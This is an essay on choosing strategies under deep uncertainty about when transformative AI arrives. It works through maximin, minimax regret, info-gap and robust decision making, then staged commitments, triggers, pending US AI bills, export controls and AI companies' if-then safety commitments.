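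The borrower can also be right about AI and still lose everything. If shares fall by half in 2027 and then rise sixfold by 2029, an investor who didn't borrow triples their money, but the borrower is wiped out in 2027. If shares fell by 45% instead, the borrower would keep a tenth of their money, provided the lender didn't force a sale first. Nobody's forecast of transformative AI is precise enough to distinguish a 45% fall from a 50% one.

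A little borrowing can be sensible for someone with a large secure income and nothing that depends on the outcome, but it is riskier for an organisation with salaries to pay. If the directors spend $12.7 million by the end of 2028, they will have about $7.3 million left. If half of that is in AI shares and they have no debt, a 60% fall in those shares would leave them with $5.1 million, barely above a 12-month reserve. Their donors may well hold the same shares and stop giving in the same month, so the directors should keep at least that reserve in cash or short-term government bonds.

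## Choosing a strategy when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Every calculation so far has used the directors' 40% chance of early arrival or an alternative figure. That 40% is the average of three opinions, and averaging can't remove a mistake that all three forecasters share. The directors could also reasonably doubt that "40%" tells them much more than "quite possibly", because the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward three times in one year.

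*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations in which decision-makers do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions with consequences. Roulette involves only ordinary uncertainty, because everyone agrees on the odds. The directors face deep uncertainty on both counts, since their forecasters disagree about when transformative AI will arrive and nobody has a tested model of how a $15 million campaign changes what AI companies do.

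More information may not end the disagreement over timelines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one large survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Companies would need time to put such machines to work, but 69 years is long enough that the wording probably explains some of the gap.

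### Maximin, minimax regret and info-gap analysis

Suppose the directors have three plans. All-early puts everything into emergency work, all-late puts everything into a slow research programme, and the mixed plan does some of both. The table gives illustrative figures for how much good each plan does in each scenario.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value at 40/35/25 | Worst result | Largest regret |
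|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-early | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixed | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6.1 | 5 | 5 |
| All-late | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 | 1 | 9 |

With the planning probabilities, the mixed plan has the highest expected value. Two older rules choose it without using any probabilities.

*Maximin*, a rule that the mathematician Abraham Wald brought into statistics, means choosing the plan whose worst possible result is best. Here that is the mixed plan, which does at least 5 units of good whatever happens, while each of the others could do only 1.

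*Minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, picks the plan whose largest shortfall from the best available result is smallest. The directors find the best result in each scenario: 10 for early arrival, 7 for middle and 10 for late. Subtracting the mixed plan's results from these gives regrets of 4, 0 and 5, so its largest regret is 5, compared with 9 for each of the other plans.

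Savage had a good reason for counting shortfalls instead of results, which he illustrated with a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new ladder costs 1 unit, while using the old one gains 1 unit if it is sound and loses 10 if it breaks. Under maximin, the owner buys a new ladder and ignores even a free safety test, because no test can improve on a loss of 1 unit if the old ladder is defective. Under minimax regret, the test is useful because it reduces the owner's largest expected regret. Without the test, that regret is 2 units, for replacing a sound ladder. Following a test that is right 99% of the time reduces it to 0.09 units.

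The table also shows that the directors may need to know little about the probabilities. Ada's forecast favours all-early, by 7.7 units to 6.1 for the mixed plan. Carla's favours all-late, by 7.1 to 6.0, and Bruno's favours the mixed plan. The mixed plan is worth about 6 units under all three forecasts. All-early does 4 units more good than the mixed plan if AI comes early and, on average, 4 units less if it doesn't, assuming that middle and late arrival keep their ratio of 35 to 25. All-early is therefore better than the mixed plan only if the chance of early arrival is above 50%, so the directors don't need to settle whether it is 35% or 45% to choose between the two.

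*Info-gap analysis*, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from an estimate and measures how wrong the data and models can be before a plan stops giving an adequate result (*Info-gap Theory of Decision*). Let *r* be the minimum adequate result and *U*(*h*) the set of all possibilities within a distance *h* of the estimate. A plan's robustness is the largest *h* for which it achieves at least *r* everywhere in *U*(*h*).

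Suppose the directors would accept an expected value of 4.5 units. All-early achieves this unless the chance of early arrival is below about 30%, so the directors' estimate could be ten percentage points too high. All-late achieves it unless the chance is above 47.5%, so the estimate could be 7.5 points too low. The mixed plan always achieves it, because even its worst result is 5.

Ben-Haim also considers *opportuneness*, a plan's ability to benefit from a favourable surprise. If the directors hoped for an expected value of 7 units, the all-early plan would reach it if the true chance of early arrival were about 62%, but the mixed plan would not reach it at any chance.

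Ben-Haim (2012) argues that a plan that tolerates a wider range of errors is sometimes also more likely to turn out adequate, even if nobody can say how much more likely. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician, objects in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that info-gap is maximin under another name and that it only examines the area around the estimate. The second objection matters more under deep uncertainty. If 40% is a poor guess, a plan that works anywhere between 30% and 50% may still fail, because the true probability could be well outside that range.

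### When robustness is expensive

In the first table, the mixed plan was robust and also had the highest expected value, so there was no trade-off between the two. Suppose instead that each half of the plan is too small to work, because the campaign can't reach enough officials and the research programme can't hire a full team.

| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value at 40/35/25 | Worst result | Largest regret |
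|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-early | 10 | 3 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixed, below working scale | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.35 | 2 | 8 |
| All-late | 1 | 6 | 10 | 5.0 | 1 | 9 |

If the directors followed maximin or minimax regret, they would still choose the mixed plan and give up 2.95 units of expected value, more than half of what all-early offers. In return, their worst result would rise from 1 to 2 and their largest regret would fall from 9 to 8. Savage thought minimax regret most acceptable when the largest regret under its choice is much smaller than under the other serious options, but here it is only slightly smaller. With info-gap analysis, the directors would avoid the mistake of choosing the mixed plan, because that plan can't provide 4.5 units under any probabilities.

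Whatever the probabilities, at least one of all-early and all-late has a higher expected value than this mixed plan. A coin toss between those two plans would average 5.5 units if AI came early, 4.5 if it came in the middle period and 5.5 if it came late, which beats the mixed plan in every case. If the directors added the toss as a fourth option and judged it by these averages, it would also beat the mixed plan under maximin and minimax regret. In the first table, the toss would improve on the mixed plan only slightly, lowering the largest regret from 5 to 4.5.

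Few boards would toss a coin to decide how to spend $20 million, but two similar organisations can get the same average result without a coin if one works only on early AI arrival and the other only on late arrival. An organisation that wants to hedge but can't afford two working projects should therefore look for a partner before it splits its budget.

It should also find out how much it loses by dividing its effort. With the planning probabilities, the mixed plan in the first table does better than the all-early plan only if dividing the effort reduces the mixed plan's benefit by less than 13%.

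### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* (RDM) uses a computer to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Lempert and Popper began developing it at RAND in the early 1990s, when one was working on climate change and the other on Eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies. Their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, wanted to know how imperfect models could help governments prepare for the next war instead of the last one. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners ask which actions today will serve their long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

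The process has four steps:

1. The people who have to decide agree on their goals, list what they don't know and propose one or more plans. They often start with the plan they already have.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time, and record how well each plan does.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that separate a plan's failures from its successes.
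4. The decision-makers weigh the cost of fixing each weakness, revise their plans and start again, until they have a plan whose remaining weaknesses they can accept.

In 2007, RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, but did not account for climate change. According to Lempert and colleagues, RAND tested the plan in 200 cases with different climates, costs and rates of progress on recycling. The agency counted a case as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than expected. The plan failed in about 120 cases.

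RAND considered six uncertain factors. High costs came from three conditions occurring together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it reaching the underground reserves, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water. The agency then tried revising its plan. Checking supply against demand every five years, and correcting the plan if the gap grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency chose to do this and to expand recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. Adding every improvement RAND tested would have removed nearly all of them but would have been harder to carry out.

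RDM can also show people what they would have to believe to prefer one option. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it eventually did. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury expected the guarantee to cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the result depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and on how much Congress would compensate uninsured owners afterwards. At almost any level of compensation other than zero, the guarantee saved taxpayers money.

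The directors can do a small version on paper by varying the chance of early arrival (20%, 40% or 60%) and the share of its benefit that the mixed plan in the first table keeps after dividing its effort (100%, 80% or 50%), which gives nine futures. If a plan counts as failing when its expected value is below 4.5 units, each of the three plans fails in three futures. All-early fails when early arrival is only 20% likely, all-late fails when it is 60% likely, and the mixed plan fails when it keeps only half its benefit.

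These failures are equally common, but the directors can investigate only the mixed plan's weakness before they commit. They can ask the campaigners and the researchers what the smallest budget is that would achieve anything. If dividing the effort would ruin both projects, the directors can find a partner for one project. The two organisations would then average between 5.0 and 5.3 units each, which is enough to pass in all nine futures.

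### Tests of AI policy in 2025 and 2026

Governments and research groups have begun to test AI policies against several futures, though most do so in meetings rather than with a computer model. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for officials to test their policies in, and departments across government had already used an earlier set. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The office gives no probabilities, so a department can't use the scenarios to justify preparing only for the most likely one.

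RAND has used crisis exercises for a similar purpose. By late 2025, Girven and colleagues there had run 52 two-hour exercises with officials, researchers and industry leaders, based on nine hypothetical crises involving AGI. The exercises were meant to prepare people for such a crisis, not to predict one.

In July 2026, the Partnership on AI and the Windfall Trust brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations to Washington to look for economic policies worth starting now. The participants considered a slow future, in which work becomes less secure, and a fast one, in which jobs disappear more quickly than new ones appear. According to the Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*, one proposal that drew support was to expand existing programmes such as Medicare and Social Security, because a fast transition might leave no time to create new ones. But many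 participants worried that their proposals might be too weak for the fast future. A search for measures that suit every future can easily end this way, because the measures everyone accepts may have the same weakness as the under-sized mixed plan.

Sarma and colleagues separate investments that help on any timeline from policies that make sense only on some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety rules, because they assume that AI will come soon. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that governments should be able to act early and scale up their response, which would let them start with a modest measure without being stuck with it.

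In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come closest to maximin. They recommend that the United States prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, by making its AI industry more resilient and learning to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Because their strategy does not try to win the race to AGI, the United States could lose a lot by following it if the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage, but would lose little if that advantage is small or brief.

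### Which futures and plans to include

A rule that ignores probabilities gives more power to whoever writes the list of futures. Suppose the directors add a future in which AI arrives so suddenly that almost nothing they do matters. All-early achieves 0.3 units there, the mixed plan 0.2 and all-late nothing. In the first table, maximin now selects all-early over the mixed plan because of a difference of 0.1 units. It would do so even if everyone agreed that this future had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

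Minimax regret resists that change, but a colleague could alter the directors' decision under it by proposing a plan that nobody wants. Suppose someone proposes a giant research programme that does 15 units of good if AI comes late and nothing otherwise. It has the lowest expected value of any plan in the first table, 3.75 units. Its largest regret is 10, so minimax regret rules it out too. But listing it raises the best possible result for late arrival from 10 to 15. The mixed plan's largest regret then rises from 5 to 10, while all-late's stays at 9, so the rule selects all-late instead of the mixed plan.

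RDM reduces these problems by testing many futures, but it doesn't remove them. The water plan failed in 120 of 200 cases, but that number depended on which climates the analysts included, so it did not mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing. If the directors tested chances of 10%, 20% and 40% for early arrival instead of 20%, 40% and 60%, all-early would fail in six of the nine futures and all-late in none. Choosing the plan with the fewest failures treats every listed future as equally likely, which is itself a forecast. The description of when a plan fails is more trustworthy than the number of failures.

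The philosophy paper *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) assesses *robust satisficing*, the norm behind RDM, which is to choose a plan that does well enough across a wide range of futures. Anyone who follows this norm still has to decide what counts as well enough. If the directors had set their standard at 5.5 units instead of 4.5, the partnership with another organisation would have failed in all nine futures.

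The familiar argument that governments should plan for AI to arrive early also relies on the worst case, because it assumes that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. In its favour, Sarma and colleagues note that if AI comes late, a government that started early will still have gained useful expertise and ways to evaluate AI. Against it, they note that premature rules can protect large companies from competitors and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions lost this way. The argument can also justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always some catastrophe that spending more might prevent.

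I think that is a good reason to keep using probabilities, even rough ones. The directors can rank their plans by expected value, see which would do badly if the forecast were wrong, and work out how much expected value they would lose by choosing a more robust plan. By Ada's forecast, for example, choosing the mixed plan in the first table means giving up 1.6 of 7.7 units, about a fifth. A board that distrusts Ada's 70% might accept that. It should refuse to give up more than half, as in the second table, unless a bad result would threaten its survival.

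### The feeling of regret

In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that one of the mistakes people make about timelines is choosing a plan to minimise the feeling of regret rather than to do the most good. People imagine spending five years on a project that AI makes obsolete just before it is finished, and they avoid the project because they would feel like a "chump", even though a decision can be right and still turn out badly.

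In Savage's rule, regret is the difference between two results, regardless of how anyone feels about it. Savage preferred the word "loss" because he worried that "regret" sounded emotional and would mislead people.

Trying to avoid the feeling of regret and minimizing the largest regret in Savage's sense can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a researcher can do a quick project worth 1 unit or a slow one worth 10 if it finishes in time and nothing if it doesn't. As in the earlier example of a project that ends in 2031, AI has a 55% chance of arriving first. The slow project will probably leave the researcher feeling foolish, but its expected value is 4.5 units. Its largest regret is only 1 unit, the value of the quick project. The quick project's largest regret is 9 units, so the minimax regret rule favors the slow one, as Ord does.

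The feeling of regret is a poor guide because some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If AI overtakes a researcher's project, the researcher knows what they lost, but someone who gave up a slow project in 2027 may never find out what it would have achieved by 2031. Savage's minimax regret rule counts both losses.

Ord's criticism does apply to the formal rule when the rule gives up a lot of expected good for little protection, as in the second table. He would also object to an organisation that splits its money to avoid being accused of ignoring a scenario. That would be minimising blame, which neither Ord nor Savage recommended.

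### Mowshowitz's two-sided test

In November 2026, Mowshowitz criticized plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if events take longer. Those two criticisms can serve as a simpler test of a strategy. Mowshowitz takes both possibilities seriously because past measurements of AI progress are noisy, and when progress is exponential, a small change in how fast it accelerates can move a forecast date a long way. Companies or governments might also slow development down.

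Planners can use this test without agreeing on a probability. They only need to believe that AI could transform the world in 2027 and that it could take much longer. Unlike maximin, the test doesn't rank plans by their worst result alone, so an organisation can still put most of its effort where it expects to do the most good.

The first half of the test is hard to pass if it requires a plan to succeed by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it that soon, and concludes that the world needs more time. It is more useful to require that some part of the plan reduce the danger, or gain more time, during 2027. The test also suits an organisation or a whole field better than a single project, because an eight-year research programme fails on its own but can be part of a plan that passes.

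The directors' $15 million campaign fails the second half of the test because it leaves no money for 2028. The $7.5 million version leaves enough to keep the organisation open until mid-2029, so the directors have a fallback if AI takes longer. To pass the first half as well, the smaller campaign has to aim for safeguards that can take effect during 2027. An executive order might take effect in time, but an ordinary California bill that takes effect in January 2028 would be too late.

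## Committing in stages: laws, triggers and lead times

In January, the directors could pay for only the slow preparatory work for the smaller campaign. In the spring, after another round of forecasts, they could decide about the rest of the $7.5 million. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later *option value*.

### When waiting pays

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why a firm can gain by postponing even a profitable investment. In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected revenue is worth $2,200 today, so building now has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the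 price rises, its expected profit in today's money is 0.5 × (3,000 − 1,600/1.1) = $773.

Waiting is better here because the firm can't recover the $1,600, will know more in a year and can still build then. If it could resell the factory at full price, it should build at once.

With AI, it may not be possible to act later. In a related point about environmental policy, Pindyck argued in 2000 that a government that waits avoids sinking money into a rule it may not need, but the pollution that builds up meanwhile can be as permanent as that spending.

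Whether a government can safely wait depends on its *lead time*, the time between starting an action and its taking effect. If a law takes 24 months to pass and apply, and the government starts only when it gets six months' warning of a disaster, the law will take effect 18 months too late. If officials have already drafted the law and hired people to enforce it, so that only four months' work remains, they can wait for the warning.

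### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a measure costs 10 units and would prevent a harm of 50 units that has a 30% chance of occurring. Acting now is worth 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 units. Waiting without preparing is worth nothing if the warning would come too late.

The government could instead spend 1 unit on preparation and adopt the measure only if it sees a *trigger*, an observation that everyone involved has agreed on in advance. Suppose the trigger catches 70% of real cases in time and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no danger. The plan is then worth

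0.3 × 0.7 × (50 − 10) − 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 8.4 − 0.7 − 1 = 6.7 units.

Waiting for the trigger is better than acting now, even though the trigger misses three in ten real dangers, because the government rarely pays 10 units when there is no danger. The advantage disappears if the trigger catches fewer than about 56% of real dangers.

The best plan also depends on how likely the harm is.

| Chance of the harm | Act now | Prepare, then wait for the trigger |
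|---|---|---|
| 5% | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| 10% | −5.0 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 40% | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| 60% | 20.0 | 15.4 |

Below about 7%, the government should do nothing. Between 7% and 38%, it should prepare and wait for the trigger, and above 38% it should act now.

A fast takeoff makes triggers less reliable because there is less time between the first clear sign and the harm. Suppose the trigger catches 85% of real cases in a slow takeoff but only 35% in a fast one. The directors think a fast takeoff is 43% likely overall, so the trigger would catch about 64% of cases and the staged plan would be worth 5.9 units. They think a fast takeoff is 60% likely if AI arrives early. In that case, detection falls to 55% and the staged plan is worth 4.9 units, slightly less than acting now. Someone who expects AI to arrive soon and then advance quickly should therefore do more in advance and rely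 less on warnings.

A more sensitive trigger can help. In the example, each extra percentage point of detection adds 0.12 units to the plan's value, and each extra point of false alarms subtracts 0.07. A trigger that catches 90% of real cases but gives false alarms 40% of the time makes the plan worth 7.0 units, up from the original 6.7. But the calculation leaves out lost trust, and officials who have responded to two false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

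Lawmakers also have good reason to act earlier if a working repeal clause lets them undo the measure. Suppose they could act now, learn later whether the danger was real, and get back 6 of the 10 units by repealing the measure if it wasn't. The expected cost of acting now would fall from 10 units to 5.8, and acting now would be worth 9.2 units, more than waiting for either trigger.

### How to plan in stages

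Flood planners already commit in stages. In 2013, the Dutch water researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a method they called *dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners work out the conditions under which each defence would stop being good enough, and which defences could replace it. They then watch for signs that those conditions are approaching, so that they can build the replacement in time.

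Suppose a dike is safe until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres, and raising the dike takes 20 years. If the sea rises one centimetre a year, work has to start once it has risen by 30 centimetres, but if it rises two centimetres a year, work has to start at 10 centimetres. The trigger therefore depends on how fast the danger is growing as well as how much the defence can take.

AI requires much earlier triggers. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow about 23-fold in 18 months. A law that needs 18 months to take effect would therefore have to be triggered when time horizons are about one twenty-third of the length at which the law must be in force. Nobody knows what that length is.

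A planner can apply the method to AI in five steps:

1. List what would have to be in place in each scenario, and how long each item takes.
2. Start with the slowest necessary work that can still finish in time.
3. Choose triggers that leave enough time for the remaining work.
4. Name the person who decides whether a trigger has occurred, and give that person the authority and money to act.
5. Set a date on which the commitment ends or comes up for review.

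The table shows the first two steps for the directors, with illustrative lead times.

| Work | Lead time | Latest start, if needed by January 2028 | Latest start, if needed by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of an emergency order | 3 months | October 2027 | October 2032 |
| A trained policy team | 9 months | April 2027 | April 2032 |
| An ordinary California law | 12 months | January 2027 | January 2032 |
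| Methods for verifying a pause | 5 years | Too late | January 2028 |

The slowest item can't help in the first case, but to be ready for 2033 the directors or someone else must start it within about a year. Ord gave Wiblin an example of why such work takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they had given up some of their bombers, and eventually someone suggested sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks such solutions take long thought, and complains that many people who call an AI agreement unverifiable have spent less than a day on the question.

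A trigger is of little use unless people have agreed what to do when it occurs. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition told the Senate that the summer's incidents with groups of AI agents required a strong response. It asked for binding standards, independent audits and room for stronger state laws. But the Senate had not agreed in advance how to respond to such incidents, so the letter could only start that debate.

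The review date needs a default outcome in case nobody can agree by then. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause because development resumes automatically after a pause, while under a moratorium someone has to make the case for resuming it. A temporary safety rule that lapses unless lawmakers renew it has the opposite default to a moratorium. That suits a rule that would do harm if AI came late, but it is dangerous if AI is likely to arrive just after the rule expires.

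The directors could begin in January with $2 million for legal drafting and a small policy team. At the end of April, they would raise the total to $7.5 million if a governor's office or a senior legislator had agreed to sponsor the text and they still put the probability of early arrival above 19%. Below 19%, even the half-sized campaign fails the survival test. A board member who doesn't work on the campaign would make the April decision. The campaign would end in December unless the board voted to renew it. If nobody sponsored the text, the directors would have lost 10% of their reserve instead of 37.5%.

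Staging also has drawbacks. Good lobbyists may refuse a four-month contract, and officials may not return calls from a group that could be gone by summer. In the worked example, preparing is better than acting now as long as it costs less than 2.7 units. If a campaign can't hire anyone without a full year's money, preparing may well cost more than its equivalent of that limit.

### Whether governments should act on speculative forecasts

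The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. Knowing the lead times can ease it. Ord's town near a volcano can wait for tremors before it evacuates, but it has to start on the earthworks sooner. Ord adds in the Forethought essay that uncertainty about AI will probably last until events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

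Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to basing policy on such forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that nobody has past cases of AI-caused extinction to count, as insurers do with car crashes, or a tested theory to calculate from, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path. They therefore regard the published figures as personal judgments expressed with unjustified precision. A track record also can't show who is good at forecasting an event that happens at most once. They think a government risks its legitimacy when it restricts people's freedom because of such contested beliefs, and they favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

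Their argument is weaker against timeline forecasts than against extinction forecasts, because anyone can check within a year or two whether a forecaster predicted AI's abilities correctly. But a good record of predicting how AI will do on next year's programming tests doesn't prove that someone can predict when AI will transform civilisation.

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) sympathises with them more than most people who share her worries about AI do. She compares science to a court that excludes rumours even when they are probably true. Such strict standards slow science down. After Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, scientists took about 80 years to reach something like a consensus. Cotra still wants to keep the standards because she expects relaxing them would be more likely to lead to bans on vaccines than to careful AI rules.

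She also thinks the same standards have a serious chance of getting people killed, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. A randomised trial by METR suggested that early 2025 AI tools slowed programmers down. When her colleagues tried to test tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI. Even so, Cotra hopes scientists can agree on enough in time to justify serious technical standards.

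Staging can narrow this disagreement, because people don't need to agree on a probability to agree on a first step. In the worked example, someone who puts the harm at 8% and someone who puts it at 35% should both pay for preparation. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept a government team that can test AI systems, because it would be useful whatever the risk. They would have much better grounds to oppose a training ban, which is expensive and hard to justify to people who don't believe the forecast.

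### The bills before Congress

Laws have long lead times. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on the most advanced AI that Congress had by December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

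| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before any advanced model's release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

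Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal, partly because it would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. They think its biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

The table shows how likely transformative AI is to arrive before the law applies, assuming arrival is equally likely at any time within each of the directors' three periods.

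| Whose probabilities | Most measures, if the bill passes in January 2027 | Most measures, if it passes in January 2028 | Emergency powers, if it passes in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 53% | 71% | 35% |
| Pool | 30% | 43% | 20% |
| Bruno | 26% | 38% | 18% |
| Carla | 11% | 18% | 8% |

The January 2027 column is optimistic. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and its successor must reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

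AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* forecasts that AI companies will build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If every date in that range were equally likely, an 18-month wait starting now would end too late in only about 6% of cases. But the same group's November forecast puts the median arrival date of a superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. On that forecast, even a bill passed in January 2027 would probably apply too late to govern that system's first months.

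An agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. But the emergency power will be of little use if the evaluators arrive 18 months after it, because the Secretary may not know which model to halt. Congress could fund the hiring now, since it is the slowest work, and settle the standards later. If the bill passes in January 2027, the pooled forecast implies that cutting the delay from 18 months to six would lower the chance of AI arriving during that delay from 30% to 10%.

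A smaller proposal would do little more than create an option to act later. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Developers could keep training and selling AI, and a later decision to stop a system would take far less time to carry out.

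A small first step can also use up lawmakers' willingness to take a larger one. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticizes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and fears that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act try to avoid this problem. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls their proposal a floor that leaves states free to go further, and promises that the law will adapt as the technology changes.

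An expiry date doesn't always protect against this either. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2026, the override would have lasted until the end of 2029, a year longer than the whole period the directors count as early arrival. The time limit would therefore have made no difference to anyone worried about early arrival.

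The executive branch can move faster. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers less than a month, until 31 December, to hire external safety auditors. A later administration could drop such a requirement just as quickly.

### Export controls on early and late timelines

A policy is harder to stage when it provokes reactions that nobody can undo. Ord worries, for example, that American chip controls spur China to make its own chips. Suppose the controls do 10 units of good if AI comes early and 3 if it comes in the middle period, but 8 units of harm if it comes late. With the directors' probabilities, their expected value is 4 + 1.05 − 2 = 3.05 units. With Ord's March forecast, it is 1 + 0.9 − 4.8 = −2.9 units. People who agree on every effect of the controls can still disagree about whether to impose them because their timeline forecasts differ.

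Defenders of the controls reply that a lead over China makes caution possible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development but insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He would keep the controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. He puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, so losing a few months would use up much of the time available for slowing down. Defenders can also point out that China set up a national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, and that the controls cover chipmaking machines as well as chips. Ord's objection therefore applies only to the extra effort the controls provoked, minus whatever the restrictions on machines held back.

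A review date can't reverse that extra effort, so a government should ask for stronger evidence before it starts such a policy than before it passes a rule it can fully undo. By late 2026, though, China has had four years to react, so much of the harm Ord describes may already be unavoidable. That makes the case for lifting the controls weaker than the case against imposing them was.

### If-then commitments at AI companies

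Companies have tried to use triggers too. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model gains a specific dangerous ability, and to delay the model's release or development if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't get that help.

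The idea appeals to people with different timelines because a company that thinks the ability is 20 years away gives up nothing by making the promise. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks of this kind.

Anthropic has kept the easier part of its promise, adding protections, at least once. In May 2025, it turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trigger was sensitive enough that Anthropic acted without waiting for proof.

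The promise to delay has held up less well. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready, arguing that the world could be less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. Both companies had made their promises when they had little to lose by keeping them. As dangerous abilities came closer, they had more to lose, because a delay would now mean losing ground to competitors.

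The companies also decide for themselves whether a trigger has occurred. METR thought Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but honest reviewers could easily disagree about that. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a trigger that nobody outside the company can observe.

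Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that pass some threshold of ability. It is easier for an inspector to count chips than to agree with a company about how dangerous a model is. But the limit is less precise, because it also slows harmless research. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, since the alternative is to trust companies to judge their own risks.

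### Anthropic's training delay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to alignment and related work.

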